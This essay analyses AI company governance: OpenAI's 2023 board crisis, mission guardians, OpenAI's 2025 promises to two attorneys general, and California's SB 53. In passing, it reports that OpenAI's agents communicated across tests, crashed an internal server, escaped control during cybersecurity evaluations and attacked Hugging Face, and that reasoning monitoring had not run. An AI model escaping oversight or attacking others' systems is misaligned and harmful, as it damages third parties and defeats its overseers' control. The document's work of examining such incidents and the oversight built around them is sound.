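The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples, but later reporting did, such as that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

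At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, former directors testified that Altman had misled them (Gioino, *Harvard Law*, 2026). Their sworn testimony is some evidence for the reason they gave in 2023 for firing him, though they were also defending their own decision. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't show whether it believed them.

The testimony also doesn't show that the board acted to prevent a dangerous release. Directors can't supervise safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them, but a board might dismiss the head of any company for misleading it.

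### Why a valid power failed

Altman's dismissal was legally valid, but staff and investors got the board to reverse it without a court by threatening to withdraw what OpenAI needed to function. The company depended on its researchers for its work and on Microsoft for money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes Microsoft as an "investor-supplier" and the workforce as irreplaceable. Training large models also takes enormous computing resources, which a charity's directors could not have replaced in a weekend.

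Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat believable. Suppose an employee owned shares worth $1 million if OpenAI survived and nothing if it collapsed, and that a job at Microsoft would bring her $600,000 to make up for losing them. If she thought the chance of collapse was 10%, staying would be worth $900,000, so she would stay. If she thought it was 80%, staying would be worth only $200,000, and she would leave. The letter made a collapse look more likely, so each signature gave the next person more reason to sign. Signing also required little sacrifice, because nobody would have to move if the board gave in.

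These figures are invented, and many employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly. But employees who own shares have a financial reason to side with a commercially successful chief executive. Murati and Sutskever, two of the people the board most needed, also signed. The board had just put Murati in charge, and Sutskever had helped remove Altman.

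The directors still had the legal right to refuse. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer said their duty could not be to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

That may have been legally right, but if the directors had closed OpenAI, its staff would probably have built similar systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone. Giving in at least left the company under a nonprofit's control, so it may have been the better choice even for someone who cared only about safety.

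OpenAI's board was in a much weaker position than the English Parliament after 1688, because the king needed taxes that only Parliament could grant, while the board had nothing comparable to withhold.

### Could a better-prepared board have won?

The way OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman made it easier for staff to revolt. The board told its largest investor only minutes before the announcement, and the interim chief executive it appointed lasted two days. Employees had to decide whom to trust without any published examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty. The former directors' sworn account became public two and a half years later, too late to affect the outcome.

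A more careful board might have agreed terms with a successor beforehand, published its evidence and reassured employees about their shares. Staff would still have faced a difficult decision, but they would have known the reasons for it. That could have made a real difference, though consulting more people would also have increased the risk that Altman heard of the plan and organised against it.

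The directors at Ben & Jerry's prepared and still lost. They took a year to go from a resolution to an announcement, then gave almost 18 months' notice that the licence would end. Unilever used the time to arrange the deal with Zinger. Poor preparation is therefore a good explanation of how quickly OpenAI's board lost, but it can't fully explain why both boards lost.

### The argument for letting investors remove guardians

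Critics of mission guardians usually worry that the guardians will do too little, because companies need investors' money and staff want their shares to rise. "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" makes this argument and treats Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted from its original commitments.

Fried and Reiter raise the opposite worry, that guardians may do too much. An ordinary director who destroys a company's value can expect investors to replace her, but a self-appointed guardian has no such fear. The company also can't pay her for doing the job well, because nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" precisely enough. She may therefore take large, ill-judged risks with other people's money.

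They call the result "double trouble", meaning that guardians harm or endanger investors and achieve the opposite of their mission. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever suffered boycotts and lawsuits while Zinger gained permanent rights. At OpenAI, investors came close to losing everything, Altman kept his job, and most of the directors who had wanted to remove him lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, who had reputations for caring about safety, later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

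Their remedy is an override that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as in the Anthropic arrangement described earlier. Fried told Gioino that guardians "don't want to be thrown out", so they will back down if investors strongly object. They can still push the company in a safer direction, but only to a limited extent. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override also makes guardians less able to protect the public and more likely to do too little.

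### How much can two failures prove?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians could override investors and had a mission sharply at odds with profit. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies depend on the companies' profits, and Patagonia, which has no outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave only two companies where investors couldn't remove the guardians and one where they could.

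Two failures out of two are weak evidence that most such arrangements fail. If only half eventually failed, two picked at random would still both be failures a quarter of the time. Ben & Jerry's arrangement also lasted about 21 years before the conflict became public. In that time, the directors may have won private concessions like the one at the Waterbury plant, which would be easy to miss because they caused no scandal.

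The harm is also hard to measure. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but the Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite links his departure to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. Sutskever and Murati might have left OpenAI anyway, and both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, but he doesn't say which.

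"Double trouble" still fairly describes the two crises, in which the directors took great risks and ended up further from their goals. It is less clear that they failed because they had too much power. If Ben & Jerry's directors had controlled the trademark completely, Unilever could not have given Zinger his rights. If OpenAI's staff had had nowhere else to go, Altman would probably have stayed dismissed. Investors might have been worse off in both cases, but the directors would have got what they wanted.

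The two criticisms are compatible, because these guardians had enough legal power to start a crisis but too little practical power to win it. Fried and Reiter partly accept this. They expect OpenAI's current directors to be cautious for now, because engineers could take an abandoned project to another company.

OpenAI's directors faced an unwritten override, which about 91% of the staff used within three days. It didn't make the directors careful, probably because they hadn't foreseen it. With a written override, guardians at least know in advance how much opposition they must survive. Trustees could hold firm with more confidence if they knew that investors couldn't reach the required majority.

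But even with a written override, employees can still put informal pressure on directors. Anthropic's researchers could also threaten to leave if the Trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, whatever the certificate of incorporation said. Fried and Reiter also wrote before the public offering, which gave Anthropic's founders and employees the power to overrule the Trust. The override may now make trustees wary mainly of upsetting management.

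Anthropic's Trust may have avoided a crisis because the override encourages compromise, or because the Trust has never seriously opposed management, so its record is inconclusive. Sutskever and Murati, who saw OpenAI's crisis from the inside, did not give their own companies similar overseers. They may have thought such overseers dangerous or useless, or they may not have wanted anyone who could fire them.

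## Are OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general being enforced?

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it made 20 promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, either of whom could have challenged the plan. These promises differ from a company policy because a state official can take OpenAI to court for breaking them. A year later, OpenAI had kept the promise that was easiest to check and seemed to be late with another, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept most of the rest. California had sued the company by then, but over the attack on Hugging Face, not for breaking these promises.

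### What the reorganisation gave up

From 2019, OpenAI capped the returns its investors could earn. Any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, so if AI made OpenAI extremely rich, most of the money would serve the public. OpenAI later decided it needed more freedom to raise billions of dollars for computing and planned to end the cap, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* recounts.

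The new public benefit corporation (PBC) has no profit cap. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit gave up a stake of about 2% and its right to all profits above the old cap in exchange for 26% of the PBC, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant. The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

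Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. The company hasn't published the details of the caps, so these figures are invented. Suppose investors and staff could together have taken the first $200 billion of profit, and the nonprofit everything after that. If total profits came to $150 billion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the old arrangement, but would get $39 billion with a 26% share. If profits came to $1 trillion, it would have received $800 billion under the old arrangement, but would get only $260 billion under the new one. The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount if total profits are about $270 billion.

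The nonprofit therefore does better if OpenAI is merely very successful, but worse in the extreme case the cap was meant for. The warrant narrows the gap by an unknown amount. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, which could influence its decisions about releasing models.

OpenAI had also reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. Both protections ended with the reorganisation.

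Under OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have run charitable projects in fields such as health and education, with no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder. After the two attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the public benefit corporation (PBC).

### The shorter mission statement

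Around the same time, OpenAI removed safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. It had changed the statement's wording six times across nine annual filings, according to Fortune (2026). The 2024 text replaced several sentences with one, in which the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). The OpenAI Foundation uses the same wording on its website.

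The change to the mission wording in the nonprofit's tax filings matters less than it might seem, because California's agreement refers to the mission in the certificate of incorporation. The agreement also requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, whose principles include long-term safety. But the short version leaves more room for argument about what the mission requires, and directors have to apply the mission when they make safety decisions.

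### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity's managers can't simply turn its assets over to investors. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated in 2015, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to help. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

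California's attorney general supervises charitable assets under a separate state law, which covers nonprofits from other states if they operate or hold assets in California. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so it had to satisfy both attorneys general.

States rarely intervene in a company's structure in this way. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, eventually agreed not to object to the reorganisation in exchange for OpenAI's promises.

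The attorneys general had this bargaining power because OpenAI had been a charity. Anthropic has always been a company with stockholders, so no attorney general could have demanded similar terms when it designed its Trust or sold shares to the public.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The two states obtained very similar terms. The table gives the main ones, based on the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

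| Promise | Who could notice a breach | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them | The public, if the change appeared in corporate filings | The Foundation or an attorney general could sue |
| The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or weaken the Foundation's special shares | The Foundation, and the attorneys general through advance notice of the main changes | An attorney general could try to stop the change before it happened |
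| The PBC's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Hardly anyone outside the boardroom | An attorney general could sue, but would need evidence of the directors' reasons |
| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee and the company | An attorney general could act against Foundation directors who neglected their duties |
| Foundation directors meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff do so every quarter | The attorney general's office | The office could demand the meetings, then sue |
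| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Anyone | An attorney general could ask a court to order the change |
| The PBC publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | Anyone, if the report was missing; few people, if it was misleading | An attorney general could ask a court to order publication |

California's agreement sets no fines. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which could presumably order OpenAI to do what it promised. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and it gives the public no right to sue.

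Under the earlier test, these promises are difficult to amend (A is high) because OpenAI would have to persuade the official who asked for them. The loss from a breach (L) is harder to estimate, since a company that loses in court might only have to do what it should have done earlier.

The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint directors. Without the Foundation's written approval, the PBC can't issue more of these shares, create other stock that votes on directors, or change its certificate in ways that disadvantage Class N, apart from some exceptions for ordinary stock. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights.

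Notice gives the attorney general less power than a right to refuse would. If he dislikes the change, he has three weeks to find legal grounds and go to court. The terms do help him prepare, because the Foundation must disclose all material facts, an incomplete notice doesn't count, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

A larger weakness is that several of the protections last only as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, which its board can decide to give up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and require notice. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so most of the people who can undo these protections are among those the protections are supposed to constrain.

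Other shareholders can also remove the PBC's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation's 26% stake counts in the vote, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares to remove a director without its support. Not For Private Gain calculates that a share sale in March 2026 may have reduced the stake to about 22%, in which case they would need 86%.

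The Foundation would choose the replacements, so shareholders couldn't take over the board this way. A director might still hesitate to put the mission ahead of profit if nearly all the investors disagreed.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is probably the most important promise, because directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally balance stockholders' interests against other interests, which makes their duties hard to enforce. The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so an ordinary board vote can't remove it.

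The rule doesn't clearly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as which laws to lobby for. People who care only about the mission can also disagree about what it requires. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agrees could approve a profitable release without considering the profit.

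Before the reorganisation, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as able to delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the committee's power is broader, because it can require safeguards or stop a release even if a model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policies.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far this power extends. OpenAI hasn't published the September 2024 board document that describes it in full, or the contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee its right to approve safety decisions. California's attorney general is supposed to receive the contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so he can check terms that the public can't see.

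### What the safety committee has done

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had delayed a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

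This is encouraging, since it suggests the company takes the committee's requests seriously. But Kolter didn't say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee has existed since May 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the agreements. A week's delay to finish a test would also be a much weaker sign of independence than a refusal to release a valuable product.

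In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The committee's members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the reorganisation. The hires it announced were mostly for grantmaking and general operations. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September.

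Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified at the trial. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. But the agreements give a committee of the Foundation the final say over safety, which he didn't mention.

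Even if OpenAI's committee relies on experts inside the company, those staff may be poor critics of the PBC's decisions because their pay and promotion depend on it. Part-time directors would also find it hard to detect what the staff left out.

Under the agreement, the PBC must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the Foundation lacks staff, it is more likely that it hasn't asked for them than that the PBC has refused.

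The overlap between the boards may explain why it wouldn't ask. Directors who serve on both must attend annual training on their separate duties, but the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Most of the PBC's directors must also be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten people on the Foundation's board in early September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are large OpenAI customers.

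The *OpenAI Report Card* raises further concerns about directors' investments. About two months after signing the agreement, OpenAI made a $20 billion deal with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. A financial interest doesn't show that a decision was wrong, but the agreements depend heavily on these directors' judgement, and outsiders can't see how they use it.

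### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Musk, a co-founder and early donor, argued that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose he had supported. The jury found only that he had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke its founding promises or whether a donor who sued in time could have enforced them. The verdict also didn't test the restructuring agreements, which are between OpenAI and the states.

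A time limit on suing is a particular problem when an organisation moves away from its purpose gradually. OpenAI set up a commercial business in 2019, accepted billions of dollars from Microsoft, reworded its mission several times and then proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A donor who had sued in 2019 would have struggled to show that anything serious had gone wrong, but waiting until the change is unmistakable may mean missing the deadline.

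An attorney general can act for a charity's beneficiaries without having donated to it, but he chooses when to act. Musk named California's attorney general, Bonta, in his amended complaint, and in February 2025 Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from the case (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). Bonta continued his own investigation and reached the agreement with OpenAI eight months later.

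Much of what the public knows about how the Foundation supervises the PBC comes from Kolter's and Taylor's testimony at the trial. They testified because Musk had sued, not because the agreements required it.

Other critics tried to use the evidence during the trial. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal, as Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports. He couldn't have ended the agreement alone, but he had agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, so he would have had grounds to reopen the matter if the trial had shown it was inaccurate.

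### Who knew about the problems before the attack on Hugging Face?

Two months after the trial, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack tested whether the new structure could bring a serious safety problem to the attention of people with a duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures and news reports.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
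|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team noticed that agents from separate tests were communicating, but didn't understand the significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and OpenAI didn't realise for about a week that its models were responsible |
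| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried it out |

OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation. It hasn't said whether the committee knew about any of the warnings before the attack.

If the committee knew and let the evaluations continue, its members made a decision that is hard to defend. If it didn't know, the structure failed in a different way, because its powers are of little use when nobody tells it about a problem.

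The agreement makes it quite easy for the committee not to learn about a problem. The committee's chair is entitled to the information the PBC's board regularly receives and anything else it receives about safety and security. If management tells the board nothing, it doesn't have to tell the chair anything under this provision either. The committee can ask questions, but it has to suspect a problem first. A duty to report serious incidents directly to the committee within a few days would have been easier to check and harder to avoid.

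The committee's best-known power, halting a model's release, also applies at a later stage than the one at issue, since these agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. Its general remit does cover model development, so it could probably have demanded safer tests if someone had told it in time about the decisions of late June and early July.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. That seems fair, since the question is still open, but the public evidence shows careless supervision more clearly than greed. For example, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of models' reasoning hadn't run on these evaluations. The duty applies to directors, and there is no public evidence that any director took part in the 27 June decision. To prove a breach, the state would need evidence such as board papers showing that directors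 weighed the cost of stopping.

### The deadlines of October 2026

OpenAI had until late October to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In early September it still had only one, Kolter, and the two directors it added in July had joined both boards.

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The appointment met the deadline with about seven weeks to spare.

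The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent, since nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. It also suggests that OpenAI appointed Christiano for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. Both criticisms may be right, but OpenAI could have met the deadline with a much less demanding director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

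California's wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the PBC's board. Delaware's version requires only two directors who don't serve on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment was enough.

The agreement also says that the PBC will publish "fully public reports at least annually", which most naturally means that the first was due by late October 2026. OpenAI did not appear to have published one by mid-November. It could argue that the agreement sets no starting date, or that the first report should cover a full calendar year. Neither attorney general appeared to have publicly objected to the delay.

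A missing report would be easy to notice, but an uninformative one might still comply, because the agreement only requires the report to demonstrate progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain how it defines safety and security decisions, what resources the committee has, and when the committee learned of safety incidents. OpenAI could leave all of this out and write about the Foundation's grants, which the group already expects to feature prominently.

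OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026), and its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's approval rights should prevent the PBC from using the sale to create rival voting shares without the Foundation's consent. But investors might ask the Foundation to consent, and it could agree.

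If OpenAI listed its shares, the minimum stake a shareholder needs to sue over the directors' public-benefit duties would also fall to $2 million, as it would at Anthropic. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the minimum was about $17 billion.

### Why California sued under other laws

Bonta said in 2025 he would watch OpenAI closely. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Fifteen states also formed a coalition to demand transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC.

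The California Attorney General brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The title page doesn't list a claim for breach of the 2025 agreement. He may have had good reasons for this. The state can compare OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with what happened in July, whereas a case about the directors' duty would depend on what the directors were thinking. The unfair competition law also provides for penalties, which the agreement doesn't.

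Those penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million people and counted each person as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

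Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, the Associated Press reported. That could be a much stronger deterrent, but it would be hard to calculate how much a company had earned by supervising its tests badly.

One accusation in the complaint does bear on the agreement. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to give his office "timely information about its operations" in connection with their regular meetings. If his account is correct, the state didn't get what it needed to investigate the most serious incident so far, despite that promise. OpenAI denies being uncooperative, and its spokesperson told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

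No court has ruled on the allegations. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. That order would apply to decisions like letting an evaluation continue on 27 June, which the directors' duty in the agreement may not apply to.

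## What changes when the law makes a published safety policy binding?

A company that breaks a voluntary safety policy usually risks only its reputation. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large AI developer must follow its own published safety framework or risk a penalty. But the developer still writes the framework, so the law does more to make companies keep their promises than to make them promise more.

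### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table lists these duties, based on the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Continuous |
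| Review the framework, and update it if appropriate | At least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments and outsiders' part in them | By the time of release |
| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
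| Report critical safety incidents to the same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Continuous |

A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

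Each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

The company in the earlier example gains $2 billion by escaping a promise, and the maximum penalty would cancel that gain only if a court found 2,000 violations. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. A company that skips a required test on a model used by millions of people might have committed one violation or many.

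SB 53 probably does more to raise the chance that someone proves a breach. A developer can't punish employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general that it has violated the law. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The developer must also keep unredacted copies of its published documents for five years, so investigators can later check what it redacted.

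The public learns much less, because employees' reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents and employees' reports.

The reporting duty is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, even though hundreds of agents had escaped its control.

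### Who writes the standard, and who checks?

New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act also regulate developers of the most capable models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties.

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on ten required topics | The attorney general, with no regular audit | $1 million per violation |
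| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, within the law's requirements | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Legislators set the duties, and independent experts drafted the Code; developers set their own risk tiers | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

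In Europe, a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The fines are for breaching the AI Act itself, so a company that rejects the Code can still comply with the law in another way.

The Code also sets a minimum for what a company must promise, because outsiders wrote many of its requirements. A signatory still has considerable freedom, since it decides how dangerous a model must be to reach each tier and what risk is acceptable.

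Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could find breaches that no employee reports. This would improve on California's law, which leaves the attorney general to learn of problems without audits. But if an auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will still pass.

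A law also applies to a company's rivals. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it didn't want to stop alone, and a legal duty to pause that covered every developer would have addressed much of that concern. SB 53 instead holds each company to its own framework, so a careful company can be bound to a strict rule while a careless rival is bound to a weak one.

OpenAI has supported broader legislation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company published a blueprint in June 2026 that would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law. In August, OpenAI also proposed expanding SB 53. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that large companies like OpenAI may already have the resources to absorb the cost, while competitors may not. That might give OpenAI a commercial reason to support the proposal, but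 it doesn't make stricter rules a bad idea.

### The reward for promising less

Suppose one company promises four weeks of testing before every release, then releases a model after three. Another promises "appropriate" testing and stops after one week. The first company tested for three times as long, but only it has clearly violated its framework, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise "appropriate" testing next time.

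SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics, including safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors, but it sets no minimum standard for most of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the law's floor is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

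OpenAI's legal framework shows how little a company can promise on one of these topics, the use of outside experts. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" when it assesses risks, so it could consult nobody and still keep that promise. In practice, the company has given outside assessors considerable access, much more than it has bound itself to give.

A developer still has some reasons to keep its framework strong. If it weakens the framework, it has to publish the new text and a justification, which may embarrass it in front of employees, customers and legislators. It also risks a penalty for misleading the public if it describes a weak policy as a strong one.

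But the company has 30 days to publish its explanation, so it could apparently relax a rule, release a model the same day, and explain the change four weeks later. Anthropic's same-day publication rule for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is stricter.

Legislators could set minimum standards for the most important topics to reduce companies' incentive to promise less. A minimum of three weeks' testing, for example, would catch the second company. But legislators would have to keep the standard up to date, and Anthropic found even its own testing rules hard to maintain.

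### Why companies now have two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and summarises how the company complies with the EU's Code. The table compares the two.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
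| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law | Compliance with the law in California and the EU |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control, including self-improvement |
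| Cyber capability | High and Critical levels | Three tiers, of which the upper two closely resemble High and Critical |
| Development of the most dangerous models | Must halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable; no explicit duty to halt |
| Use inside OpenAI | Requires safeguards for some internal use, though OpenAI and its critics disagree about when | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight |
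| Changes | The chief executive or a designee decides, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The legal team oversees the process; material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" |
| Publishing changes | Change log, with no fixed deadline | Change log and justification within 30 days |

The legal framework is broader in some ways. It covers smaller disasters and manipulation, part of which OpenAI used to track as persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and hasn't set any tiers for it.

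The legal framework is narrower than the Preparedness Framework in the areas where OpenAI had its most serious problems in 2026. The July attack happened during internal testing, which the legal framework only partly covers. The legal framework also omits the duty to halt work on a Critical model, which became important when Astra reached that level.

OpenAI (2026) explained that its new document shows how its practices meet emerging legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the new document, the company adds that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

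There are good reasons to have two documents. A single document would have to satisfy two legal systems as well as OpenAI's researchers, and the company might be less willing to try an ambitious new rule if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

A more suspicious reading is that the split lets OpenAI choose which of its promises the state can enforce. It can tell the public about a strict duty to halt while telling California that a different document is binding. Both readings can be true, because the same split can simplify compliance and keep the state from enforcing some of OpenAI's promises.

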